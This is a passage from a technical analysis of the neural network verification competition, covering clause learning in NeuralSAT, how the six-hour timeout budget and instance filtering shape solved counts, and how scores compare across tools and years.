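All seven tools in the first scoring could process these networks, but α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances while NNV solved 331. Marabou gave 675 correct answers and 402 that counted as wrong, which reduced its score on the benchmark to 0. The networks have one hidden layer and no unusual operations, so a lack of support for the architecture cannot explain these differences. Slow loading should not explain them either, because the organisers adjusted the 20-second timeout for each tool's start-up time.

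### NeuralSAT and clause learning

NeuralSAT takes its search strategy, conflict-driven clause learning, from solvers for logical formulas, which are also the source of the terms SAT and UNSAT. When an attempt fails, the solver records a combination of choices that caused the failure, so that it doesn't try that combination again.

For a ReLU network, NeuralSAT represents each unstable neuron by a statement that is true if the neuron is on and false if it is off. It looks for a counterexample as follows:

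1. It chooses a state for one neuron and works out which other states follow from it.
2. It computes bounds on the network's output under these conditions.
3. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, it has reached a conflict. It records a clause that forbids the combination of states responsible, and goes back to an earlier choice.
4. If the clauses leave no combination of states to try, the answer is UNSAT.

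Suppose the two-neuron network of the first section, with its property f ≤ 2.5, also had a third unstable neuron d that did not affect f. The solver might first set d on and then a off. As before, the bounds limit f to 2, so there is a conflict. Ordinary branch and bound would close this branch and later have to examine "a off" again with d off. But the conflict does not depend on d. If the solver detects this, it can record the clause "a is on", which applies whether d is on or off. Otherwise, it can only record "d is off or a is on", which excludes only the branch it has just closed.

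Short clauses are therefore much more useful than long ones. With k unstable neurons, a clause about m of them excludes 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ of the 2ᵏ combinations. For example, a clause about three neurons excludes an eighth of the combinations, regardless of k.

For 2024, NeuralSAT's developers made the tool recompute which neurons are stable as the search proceeds, examine several branches in parallel, and sometimes restart the search. In solvers of this kind, a restart keeps the clauses learned so far, so the new search can avoid earlier conflicts. The developers also emphasise that NeuralSAT needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, whereas PyRAT and NNV, for example, used different settings for different benchmarks in 2024.

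α,β-CROWN adopted a related idea the same year. Its new method, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from branches that the tool has already closed. If no counterexample can have both a and b on, then the switches of the two neurons satisfy

sₐ + s_b ≤ 1,

which expresses the clause "a is off or b is off" as a linear inequality. Bound propagation can use it like any other cutting plane. In 2022 the tool had relied on an external solver for such inequalities, and its developers say that BICCOS removes this dependence and scales to large networks.

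Clause learning uses on and off states, which the softmax and products in a transformer don't have. This may be one reason NeuralSAT proved only 11 ViT instances in 2024.

### Unsupported operations and timeouts

In the results for individual instances, a dash can mean either that the tool ran out of time or that it could not process the network at all. The teams' lists of the benchmarks they entered partly help to distinguish the two. The next table combines those lists with the solved counts, again excluding Marabou's unreliable ViT answers. NeuralSAT's 2024 figure for cGAN is from before the format correction.

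| Benchmark | Correct answers | Entered or ran without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| cGAN 2023 (21 instances) | α,β-CROWN 21, PyRAT 19, nnenum 17, NeuralSAT 14, NNV 14, Marabou 13 | – |
| cGAN 2024 (21) | α,β-CROWN 21, PyRAT 21, nnenum 17, NNV 17, Marabou 13, NeuralSAT 8 | – |
| LinearizeNN 2024 (60) | α,β-CROWN 60, PyRAT 60, Marabou 60, nnenum 59 | – |
| safeNLP 2024 (1,080) | α,β-CROWN 1,080, nnenum 963, PyRAT 863, Marabou 675, NeVer2 627, CORA 535, NNV 331 | – |
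| ml4acopf 2023 (23) | α,β-CROWN 19 | Marabou |
| ml4acopf 2024, new version (69) | α,β-CROWN 62, PyRAT 32 | – |
| YOLO 2023 (unscored) | α,β-CROWN 63, PyRAT 41 | NNV |
| YOLO 2024 (72) | α,β-CROWN 60, PyRAT 43 | – |
| ViT 2023 (200) | α,β-CROWN 79 | Marabou |
| ViT 2024 (200) | α,β-CROWN 84, NeuralSAT 11 | PyRAT |

On the 2024 ViT benchmark, eight tools gave 95 of a possible 1,600 answers across 200 instances. Five tools did not enter, leaving 1,000 answers missing. The other 505 missing answers were from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could evidently process the networks, so they mostly failed because they ran out of time or their bounds were too loose. PyRAT solved no ViT instance, although its description lists softmax as a supported function and its team entered every benchmark. The reason is not clear from the results.

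Tools sometimes stayed out of a benchmark for reasons other than a missing operation. Marabou had processed the ViT networks in 2023 but left them out in 2024, presumably because of the false proofs. NeVer2 supported only feed-forward ReLU networks, and FastBATLLNN only two-level lattices, so neither could have run on a transformer. nnenum's description likewise covers ReLU networks and linear layers. The lists also contain mistakes. NeuralSAT's 2024 list is identical to its 2023 list and omits ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, although NeuralSAT proved instances of all three.

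## How timeouts and the six-hour budget decide what counts as solved

In 2022 α,β-CROWN solved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances. It would have solved 12 if the organisers had stopped each run after 100 seconds, and seven if they had stopped it after 10. A solved count therefore depends on the time limit as well as on the tool and the network. In 2026 the average limit ranged from 20 seconds to an hour across benchmarks.

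### Six hours for each benchmark

The rule behind these limits dates from 2021. Proposers set a timeout for each instance, and the timeouts in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. Bak and colleagues give two examples, six instances of one hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each, and the reports for 2022, 2025 and 2026 repeat them. For n instances with the same timeout of T seconds, the rule is

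n × T ≤ 21,600.

A proposer who has used up the budget and wants to double the time per instance must therefore halve the number of instances. Ladner and colleagues list the total for each benchmark in 2026. The last column below is that total divided by the number of instances.

| Benchmark | Instances | Total of timeouts (hours) | Average timeout (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 6.0 | 20 |
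| CORA | 180 | 1.5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 5.6 | 100 |
| ViT | 200 | 5.6 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 | 116 |
| YOLO | 72 | 6.0 | 300 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 6.0 | 360 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 6.0 | 480 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 5.3 | about 600 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 11.5 | 600 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15.0 | 900 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 6.0 | 1,200 |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 6.0 | 3,600 |

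Several of these timeouts follow from the six-hour cap of 21,600 seconds rather than from the difficulty of the task. The 186 ACAS Xu instances get 116 seconds each, for a total of 21,576, because one more second per instance would exceed the cap. The safeNLP proposers drew 1,080 properties at random to fit the time available, and at 20 seconds each these total exactly 21,600. Traffic Signs Recognition reaches the same total with 45 instances at 480 seconds each. For TLL Verify Bench, the chosen timeout instead determines how many of the 240 networks its proposer generated enter the benchmark.

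The CORA team used only a quarter of its six-hour budget. It set a 30-second timeout to encourage faster methods, arguing that verification can take days for a single instance and that this is often hard to justify. The short timeout leaves little time for splitting. In 2026, SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, solved 147 of the 180 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved 152.

LinearizeNN and ml4acopf exceed the cap, although the 2026 rules list no exceptions. ml4acopf may exceed it because the benchmark has tripled in size since 2023, when its 23 instances would have taken 3.8 hours at 600 seconds each. Growth does not explain LinearizeNN, which has had 60 instances since it first appeared in 2024. Nine tools solved all 60 in 2026, so the generous limit may have hidden differences in speed between them.

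The solved share is also less precise when a benchmark has fewer instances. Suppose the instances are a random sample from a larger set, and a tool can solve half of that set within the timeout. The standard error of the observed share is then √(0.25/n), which is 12 percentage points for VGGNet16's 18 instances and 1.5 points for safeNLP's 1,080. Most benchmarks are not simple random samples, but longer timeouts still leave room for fewer instances within six hours, which makes the solved share less precise.

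Cost is probably the main reason for having a cap. The timeouts of all the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours. At about three dollars an hour, the price of most of the competition's machines in 2022, a tool that timed out on every instance would cost about $440 to run. Ladner and colleagues call it expensive to run so many tools on so many benchmarks. They have published the evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers before submitting.

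### Reading a cactus plot

The competition reports show running times in cactus plots, which order the instances a tool solved from fastest to slowest and plot each instance's rank against its time. The curve ends at the total number solved. Its value at an earlier time is the number the tool would have solved if that time had been the limit for each instance.

The following table does the same in numbers for VGGNet16 in 2022, using the times that Müller and colleagues published for each instance.

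| Solved within | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s | 100 s | 300 s | 600 s | 1,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| MN-BaB | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| VeriNet | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The ranking of two tools changes at the time limit where their curves cross. With a limit of 5 seconds, MN-BaB would have won. nnenum came second under the actual limit, but would have solved nothing with safeNLP's limit of 20 seconds. A curve that rises early and then stays flat, like MN-BaB's, means that the tool either solves an instance quickly or rarely solves it at all. Two tools with identical curves may have solved different instances, because a cactus plot doesn't show which ones each tool solved.

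The plots that combine all benchmarks need more caution because the timeouts differ so much. In 2026 the regular track had 3,373 instances. Of these, 1,340 (40%) came from safeNLP, CORA and LSNC-ReLU, whose timeouts average 30 seconds or less. Only 200 came from benchmarks whose timeouts average about ten minutes or more. Most instances from the three short-timeout benchmarks can't add to a combined curve after the first half-minute, so the curve must flatten then, even if the remaining instances are no harder.

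### Halving and doubling the timeout

Ladner and colleagues also publish running times for individual instances. The next table groups the times for the first 54 ACAS Xu instances (49 UNSAT and five SAT) into three ranges.

The timeout was 116 seconds, so the last column shows the answers that a timeout half as long would have cut off. ACT comes from the University of New South Wales and Bright from the University of Kent.

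| Tool | Solved | Up to 10 s | 10 to 58 s | 58 to 116 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 54 | 39 | 11 | 4 |
| Bright | 54 | 4 | 47 | 3 |
| nnenum | 53 | 38 | 13 | 2 |
| NNV | 52 | 5 | 45 | 2 |
| SobolBox | 48 | 3 | 0 | 45 |

PyRAT took a total of about 95 seconds for all 54 instances, out of a possible 6,264 seconds. Its slowest answer took 5.8 seconds, so a six-second timeout would not have removed any of its answers here. For four of the other tools, halving the timeout would have removed between two and four answers.

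SobolBox would have dropped from 48 solved instances to 3. It took between 64.9 and 69.1 seconds on each of its 45 UNSAT answers, while nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds on the same instances. SobolBox evidently searches for about the same time however hard the instance is, and it answers UNSAT when it finds no counterexample, without proving that none exists. Its developer could presumably have shortened the search to fit a shorter timeout.

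This is a general problem with applying a shorter timeout to published times. The organisers pass the timeout to each tool along with the network and the property, and teams can tune their tools to it. In 2021, for example, α,β-CROWN used a MIP solver to tighten the bounds of as many neurons as the timeout allowed. A tool given 58 seconds may therefore do better than the first 58 seconds of its 116-second run suggest.

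The effect of a longer timeout is harder to estimate, but the number of instances solved in the second half of the existing timeout gives some indication. On VGGNet16 in 2022, where the timeout was 1,200 seconds, α,β-CROWN and nnenum each solved two instances after the first 600 seconds, VeriNet solved one, and MN-BaB solved none. If doubling the timeout to 2,400 seconds had added the same number again, α,β-CROWN would have solved 17 instances and nnenum 14.

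Branch and bound is one reason to expect small gains from longer timeouts. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of branches, so doubling the time allows only one more neuron. Real searches usually grow more slowly, but the VGGNet16 times show a similar pattern. α,β-CROWN solved seven instances in the first 10 seconds, five more by 100 seconds and three more by 1,200 seconds.

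Counterexamples often depend even less on the timeout, because many tools begin with an attack that either succeeds at once or fails. α,β-CROWN found all five counterexamples among the 54 ACAS Xu instances in less than half a second each. Bright found four of them in about a third of a second and the fifth in 49 seconds.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

The running time on an unsolved instance gives at most a lower limit on the time the tool would need to solve it. An instance that timed out after 1,200 seconds might have needed 1,201 seconds or several years, and the times of the solved instances cannot show which.

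More time may also not help. One of the three VGGNet16 instances that α,β-CROWN missed in 2022 had a counterexample, which CGDTest found in 642 seconds. α,β-CROWN had as much time as CGDTest, so the difference was in how the tools searched. ERAN's developers reported in 2021 that their tool applied the same relaxations to every instance of a benchmark, and sometimes stopped without an answer when a slower relaxation might have succeeded within the timeout. An extra hour would probably not help SuperSimple either, since it never splits.

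All these cases earn 0 points, so the scores do not distinguish them. Longer runs provide better evidence. The proposer of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark had seen α,β-CROWN finish 42 of the 60 instances within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, the tool solved 38 with an average timeout of 360 seconds. If the two sets of runs used comparable machines and settings, nearly tripling the time would have added about four instances.

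### Start-up time and the speed bonus

In 2025 and 2026 the organisers measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and used it only to adjust the tool's timeouts. Müller and colleagues argue that excluding this overhead is more realistic, because in practice a user would analyse many instances without restarting the tool.

In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV had an overhead of 14.2 seconds. Without a correction, that would have left NNV 5.8 seconds of safeNLP's 20-second timeout for verification. On VGGNet16, the same overhead is about 1% of the average timeout. The correction therefore matters mainly on benchmarks with many instances that have short timeouts.

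It doesn't remove every fixed delay. Trivial networks load quickly, so the time to load a large one still counts against the tool. One-off delays can count too. NNV took 98.3 seconds on the first ACAS Xu instance in 2026 and 19.3 on the second, although nnenum proved the first in 0.99 seconds, its fastest proof among the 54. NNV's delay probably had little to do with the instance, but it brought the tool within 18 seconds of timing out. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both suggest a batch-processing mode for future editions, which could avoid repeated start-ups.

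The speed bonus of 2021 and 2022 affected the ranking but never changed which instances counted as solved. Since the organisers dropped it, answers after one second and after 115 seconds have earned the same score on ACAS Xu. A proposer who wants to reward speed now has to set a short timeout, as the CORA team did.

### Equal cost, different machines

Running a tool on a machine that is twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the timeout, but the organisers equalise the machines' prices, not their speeds. In 2021 the GPU machine had only eight virtual processors, which held back tools that needed both CPUs and a GPU. ERAN's developers reported that one type of hardware had become a bottleneck for the other, and the α,β-CROWN team expected its MIP solver to help more on a machine with stronger CPUs.

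Since 2022, teams have also been able to choose a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of GPU memory. Ten of the 13 tools used it in 2026. The other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) ran on 64 virtual processors without a GPU.

The competition doesn't cleanly test how much the choice of machine affects the number of answers, because teams usually change their software as well. PyRAT, for example, ran without a GPU in 2024 and with one in 2026, and its proofs on YOLO rose from 43 to 50 of 72, but its developers also had those two years to improve the tool.

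A well-matched algorithm can matter far more than the machine. In 2022 FastBATLLNN, a tool specialized for two-level lattice networks, came first on TLL Verify Bench with the cheapest machine, which had two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. But if a tool's calculation does not fit in the machine's memory, a longer timeout will not help unless the tool can divide the work into smaller parts.

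## Who chooses the benchmarks, and which instances are left in

Benchmark proposers set the timeouts and also choose the networks, properties and individual instances. If a proposer removes the easy instances, each tool solves a smaller share of the benchmark, even though the networks are no larger.

### From one proposal per team to a vote

In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. According to Brix and colleagues, the organisers encouraged proposers to supply a script that drew new random instances for the final run, so that teams could not tune their tools to the exact instances tested. In 2022 random instances became compulsory, and each team could submit or endorse up to two benchmarks, whose timeouts had to total between three and six hours.

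The teams gained more influence in 2024, when the organisers introduced a vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. Each track has its own ranking. Every benchmark since then has received at least one vote, so all have been scored.

The reports give no reason for the split, but it lets a new team skip the extended track without losing points in the regular one. This eases the burden of supporting every benchmark, which Brix and colleagues had suspected was deterring new teams.

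| Year | Regular | Extended | Benchmarks in the extended track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 8 | VGGNet16, ViT, Collins Aerospace, YOLO, CCTSDB YOLO, Traffic Signs Recognition, ml4acopf, LSNC |
| 2025 | 16 | 9 | apparently the same, with LSNC-ReLU in place of LSNC, plus Relusplitter |
| 2026 | 24 | 6 | Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB YOLO, adaptive cruise control, isomorphic ACAS Xu, monotonic ACAS Xu, smart turn multimodal |

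The 2025 row is partly an inference. Ladner and colleagues mark nine benchmarks as extended in their overview for 2026, but their results place seven of these in the regular track. The overview matches the 2025 split of 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, so they probably carried it over from that year.

In 2024 the vote put the network with the most parameters (VGGNet16), the one with the most inputs (Collins Aerospace) and the ViT transformers into the extended track. The regular track still had networks with up to 68 million parameters, but according to the dimensions Brix and colleagues list, no network there with more than 7.4 million parameters had more than 308 free inputs. α,β-CROWN's perfect regular score that year therefore does not show how it performs on very large networks with thousands of free inputs.

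Few teams entered the extended track. In 2024 only the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams listed all eight benchmarks, and six of those benchmarks were listed by no other team. nnenum's team listed VGGNet16, and NeuralSAT's listed VGGNet16 and Traffic Signs Recognition. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 NNV's team added VGGNet16, ml4acopf and Relusplitter to its regular-track entries, while NeuralSAT's team entered only the regular track.

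By 2026, seven of the nine benchmarks had moved into the regular track, including VGGNet16 and ViT. However, the vote is a poor guide to what the tools can solve. At least half of the participants presumably voted for Traffic Signs Recognition, since it entered the regular track, but only three of the 13 tools solved any of its instances.

Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track were new and came only in version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which can express properties that relate inputs to outputs or involve several networks. Six tools scored points in the track, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, scored on all six benchmarks. Only these two solved any instances of the smart turn multimodal benchmark, and all 50 answers were SAT.

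### What filtering does to a solved share

The organisers want the competition to bring out differences between tools, so Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid tasks that no tool can solve and tasks that every tool can solve completely. Filtering instances by difficulty is a straightforward way to follow this advice, but it makes the share of instances solved a poor estimate of how often verification succeeds on ordinary inputs.

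Challenging Certified Training shows the size of the effect most clearly, because its proposer published the results from before the selection. In those runs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, so it settled 95%. The proposer then grouped the tasks by running time and drew ten for each of the six networks:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
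- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

On the same networks, the same tool settled 95% of the original tasks within 1,000 seconds but 70% of the benchmark tasks, and timed out on the rest.

For a filter that removes only instances a simple method can prove, a short formula gives the shift. Let e be the share of instances that the simple method proves, and h the share of the remaining instances that a stronger tool proves. If the stronger tool can also prove everything the simple method does, its share without the filter is

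e + (1 − e) × h,

while the benchmark shows only h. If e is 70% and h is 50%, the tool proves 85% of all the instances but only half of those in the benchmark.

### CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The α,β-CROWN team made the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks from networks it had introduced in 2022. For CIFAR-100, it removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. It kept some images with counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the instances, so that the benchmark could expose tools that return false proofs. It chose the TinyImageNet instances in a similar way.

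(The networks are also smaller than the 2022 figures suggest. Ladner and colleagues list 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters for the two CIFAR-100 networks and 3.6 million for the TinyImageNet one, about a quarter of the numbers for 2022. The older numbers are probably file sizes, at four bytes per parameter.)

The team's 2022 measurements give a value for e. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, plain CROWN proved 72% and 76% of the images that survived a PGD attack, and on the TinyImageNet network it proved 62%. The next table combines these shares with the proofs from 2026. The "filtered" columns show each tool's proofs as a share of the instances without a known counterexample, and the other columns show the results of the formula.

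| Tool | CIFAR-100, filtered | CIFAR-100, estimate without filter | TinyImageNet, filtered | TinyImageNet, estimate without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 76% | 94% | 86% | 95% |
| NeuralSAT | 62% | 90% | 62% | 86% |
| PyRAT | 53% | 88% | 47% | 80% |

These are rough estimates, and those for NeuralSAT and PyRAT may be too high, since neither tool necessarily proves everything that plain CROWN does. They also leave out images that the network misclassifies or that an attack can make it misclassify. Even so, they suggest that the filter lowered α,β-CROWN's share on CIFAR-100 by nearly 20 percentage points. The filter also widened the gap between the tools, increasing α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT from about 4 points to 14.

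The team also chose the share of instances with counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 networks classify 52% to 55% of unaltered images correctly, and they still classify about 40% of all images correctly under attack. After the team removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust, roughly half of the remaining correctly classified images would have had counterexamples. The team kept far fewer of those with counterexamples, so most instances still require a proof.

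### ViT and the missing counterexamples

For ViT, the same team removed the images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove and those on which a thorough PGD attack (100 steps, 1,000 restarts) succeeded. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of the two models. The team did not report how many images it had removed, so e is unknown. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, or 61.5%. If the CROWN-like method had proved half of the images that survived the attack, the proved share would be about 81% with those images left in.

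Removing the counterexamples also removes a check on the tools. Brix and colleagues point out that if a benchmark has no SAT instances, nobody can show that a tool is wrong to answer UNSAT every time. They suggest requiring some SAT instances in each benchmark. The present scoring rules determine how many would be enough. Suppose a share s of the instances have counterexamples that other tools find. A program that always answers UNSAT then earns, per instance,

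10 × (1 − s) − 150 × s = 10 − 160s

points on average. This is negative once s exceeds 1/16, or 6.25%. On CIFAR-100, where the leading tools found 33 counterexamples among 200 instances, the program would score 0. On ViT, where nobody found any, it would score 100. It would also score 100 on NN4Sys, VGGNet16 and YOLO, since no tool found a counterexample on any of them in 2026.

This makes one result from 2026 difficult to interpret. ACT, which came tenth overall, received credit for UNSAT answers on all 200 ViT instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Marabou had returned the same 200 answers in 2023, and they turned out to be unreliable. ACT's answers may be sound, but the competition had no way to refute them. The competition counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect, all on ACAS Xu and Dist Shift, where other tools had found counterexamples.

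ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score on ViT from 100 to 61.5 and reduced every other tool's score in proportion. Removing ACT's result would not have changed any tool's place in the overall ranking. The team that proposed ViT acknowledges that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

It has since proposed SoundnessBench, which does the opposite by including counterexamples that are difficult for PGD to find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of 60 instances, and PyRAT found them in seven. NeuralSAT found them in 13 but gave eight answers that counted as incorrect, so it scored 0.

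### Adjusting the property instead of dropping the instance

The ml4acopf proposers adjusted how much the electricity demand could change and how large a violation each property allowed, until a simple PGD attack with a fixed random seed no longer found a counterexample. This probably leaves some instances close to the point where the property fails, which is where verification is hardest. Some of the properties were still false, as α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six counterexamples among the 69 instances in 2026.

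Adjustment can also make instances easier. For LSNC in 2024, the α,β-CROWN team drew random boxes within the region of states it wanted to certify. It scaled the width of each box to give a suitable difficulty for the timeout: half of the full width with 100 seconds for one model, and 0.3 of it with 200 seconds for the other. α,β-CROWN then proved all 40 instances. If the scaling applies to all eight listed inputs, the boxes cover

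0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4% and 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007%

of the full region's volume. A solved share of 100% therefore does not mean that the tool could certify the whole region in the same time.

The proposer of TLL Verify Bench controlled the mix of answers instead. Each property compares the network's output with a random number. The proposer aimed to place that number inside the output range half of the time, where a counterexample always exists, and outside it the other half, where one exists for only one of the two directions of the inequality. This should make 1/2 + 1/4 = 75% of the instances SAT, but 17 of 32 were SAT in 2023 and 2024, and 12 of 32 in 2026. Random samples underestimate a network's output range, but that error alone would not push the share below 75%, so the instances evidently departed from the plan in some other way.

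### When the winning team proposes the benchmarks

Benchmarks can return year after year, so one team's proposals accumulate. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team was responsible for seven of the 24 regular benchmarks: NN4Sys (with collaborators at Northeastern University), ViT, LSNC-ReLU, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO and SoundnessBench. It had filtered the instances in at least three of them with a version of its own bounding method.

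Such a filter can favour the team's tool or put it at a disadvantage. Suppose 100 images survive an attack and plain CROWN proves 70 of them robust. Tool P builds on CROWN, while Q and R use other methods.

| Tool | Proves among CROWN's 70 | Proves among the other 30 | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 15 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Q | 65 | 10 | 88.2 | 66.7 |
| R | 40 | 15 | 64.7 | 100.0 |

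The filter removes more of P's proofs than any other tool's. It helps R, which is weak on the easy images, and hurts Q, because more of Q's proofs come from those images. Scores on the filtered benchmark depend on what a tool can do beyond plain CROWN, and α,β-CROWN's developers have concentrated on this for years.

The 2026 scores give some idea of the overall effect.

| Tool | Seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team (of 700) | Seventeen others (of 1,700) |
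|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 644 (92%) | 1,700 (100%) |
| Vibecheck | 646 (92%) | 1,633 (96%) |
| PyRAT | 381 (54%) | 1,433 (84%) |
| NeuralSAT | 353 (50%) | 1,373 (81%) |
| NNV | 143 (20%) | 1,006 (59%) |

α,β-CROWN scored 100 on every benchmark that someone else had proposed, and lost points only on its own team's. Vibecheck even scored slightly higher than it on those seven. α,β-CROWN's first place in 2026 therefore did not depend on its team's proposals. However, these benchmarks did widen its lead over PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. Filtering is only one possible reason, since the seven also include transformers and an object detector, which some tools handle poorly or not at all.

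Other teams also propose benchmarks, but this does not guarantee them a good result. In 2026 CORA came eighth on the CORA benchmark. NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 instances of Relusplitter, a benchmark from the same university as NeuralSAT, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120.

### Instance counts and benchmark weights

safeNLP supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances in 2026, or 32%, but it was one benchmark of 24 and so carried 4.2% of the possible score. Equal weighting prevents two classifiers with 4,226 parameters each from deciding a third of the competition. It also means that total solved counts and overall scores measure different things.

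Bright solved 2,048 instances, 937 of them from safeNLP. This was the fifth-highest total, but Bright came seventh on points. It entered only 11 benchmarks and averaged about 91 points on each. NNV solved fewer instances but came fifth because it entered 19 benchmarks, even though it averaged only about 60 points on each. Entering more benchmarks can therefore raise a tool's score, while its total count depends heavily on its safeNLP results.

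The choice of measure makes little difference for α,β-CROWN, which solved 94% of all regular instances and an average of 93% per benchmark across the 24 benchmarks. The two figures can differ widely for weaker tools.

### How far a simple tool gets

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple in 2026 partly to measure how many instances are easy. The tool runs a PGD attack, then plain CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, but it never splits the problem. Kaulen also wanted to show what a user without specialist knowledge or large computers could achieve, and to identify benchmarks that had become so easy that they no longer separated modern tools.

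SuperSimple solved 1,551 regular instances, 46% of the total. More than half of these (823) were from safeNLP. Its average solved share per benchmark was lower, at 29% across the 24 benchmarks, counting those without a result as zero. It came ninth of 13 tools, ahead of ACT and nnenum.

It did much better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The following table shows where the difference arose.

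| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple (UNSAT + SAT) | α,β-CROWN (UNSAT + SAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 150 | 120 + 29 | 121 + 29 |
| Dist Shift | 72 | 53 + 8 | 64 + 8 |
| CORA | 180 | 21 + 126 | 25 + 127 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 + 662 | 418 + 662 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 31 + 34 | 50 + 50 |
| Relusplitter | 120 | 28 + 24 | 96 + 24 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 14 + 1 | 59 + 1 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 17 + 0 | 62 + 6 |
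| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 + 0 | 14 + 45 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 26 + 0 | 194 + 0 |
| YOLO | 72 | 8 + 0 | 66 + 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 + 11 | 27 + 11 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 + 35 | 139 + 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 + 33 | 127 + 33 |

On most of these benchmarks, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, or nearly as many. The main exceptions in the table are SAT ReLU, ml4acopf and SoundnessBench. SAT ReLU contains synthetic logic problems, and the proposers of the other two had tested or designed them against PGD. A large number of SAT answers is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is advanced, unless simple attacks fail on the same instances.

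Filtering affected the proofs just as clearly. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the proposers had removed exactly the instances that its first bounding step can prove. Its second step, which optimises the slopes, added no proofs, perhaps because it ran without a GPU and had only 100 seconds. If the proposers had kept the removed instances, SuperSimple could probably have proved many of them, and the networks would have looked much easier to verify.

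SuperSimple solved all but one of the 150 instances in MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 free inputs. It solved more of them than Vibecheck, PyRAT or NNV. SuperSimple solved only half of the ACAS Xu instances, even though MalBeWare's networks have roughly 8 to 115 times as many parameters as those of ACAS Xu.

The total of 1,551 probably understates the number of easy instances. SuperSimple has no results on eight benchmarks. These include Collins RUL CNN, where seven other tools solved every instance, and MetaRoom, where eight solved at least 90%. A loading or configuration problem seems more likely there than a lack of easy instances. But a benchmark can be easy for the leading tools without being easy for SuperSimple. Nine tools solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, where splitting the four inputs takes little computation,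 while SuperSimple solved 15.

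## Results on benchmarks used in more than one year

When a tool solves more instances of a benchmark than it did a year earlier, either the tool has improved or the benchmark has become easier. Recurring benchmarks rarely stay the same, because the rules have required newly drawn instances since 2022 and some proposers have also changed the networks, the timeouts or the share of instances with counterexamples.

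The next table covers the main recurring benchmarks. The fourth column gives the number of instances that at least one tool solved. Few reports list this figure, but it must be at least the largest number of proofs from any one tool plus the largest number of counterexamples from any one tool, because no instance can be both SAT and UNSAT. On CIFAR2020 in 2021, for example, α,β-CROWN produced 148 proofs and ERAN found 43 counterexamples, so the tools together solved at least 191 instances. A dash means no figure is available.

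| Benchmark | Timeout (seconds) | Solved by the best tool | Solved by at least one tool | Breaks in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 116 | 2021: 185 of 186; 2022 to 2026: 186 | 186 since 2022 | None in the instances |
| CIFAR2020 (unscored) | 300 | 2021: 190; 2022: 129 | 2021: at least 191; 2022: at least 130 | Apparently fewer instances in 2022 |
| MNIST FC | 120 or 300 | 2021: 70 of 90; 2022: 84 of 90 | 2021: at least 71; 2022: at least 84 | New images |
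| OVAL21 | 720 | 2021: 14 of 30; 2022: 26 of 30 | 2021: at least 14; 2022: at least 26 | New images and radii |
| NN4Sys | – | 2021: 75; 2022: 152 of 152; 2023, 2024 and 2026: 194 of 194 | All since 2022 | Different networks in 2022, more instances in 2023 |
| TLL Verify Bench | about 600 | 2022 to 2025: 32 of 32 | 32 | New properties; SAT instances fell from 21 in 2022 to 17 in 2023 |
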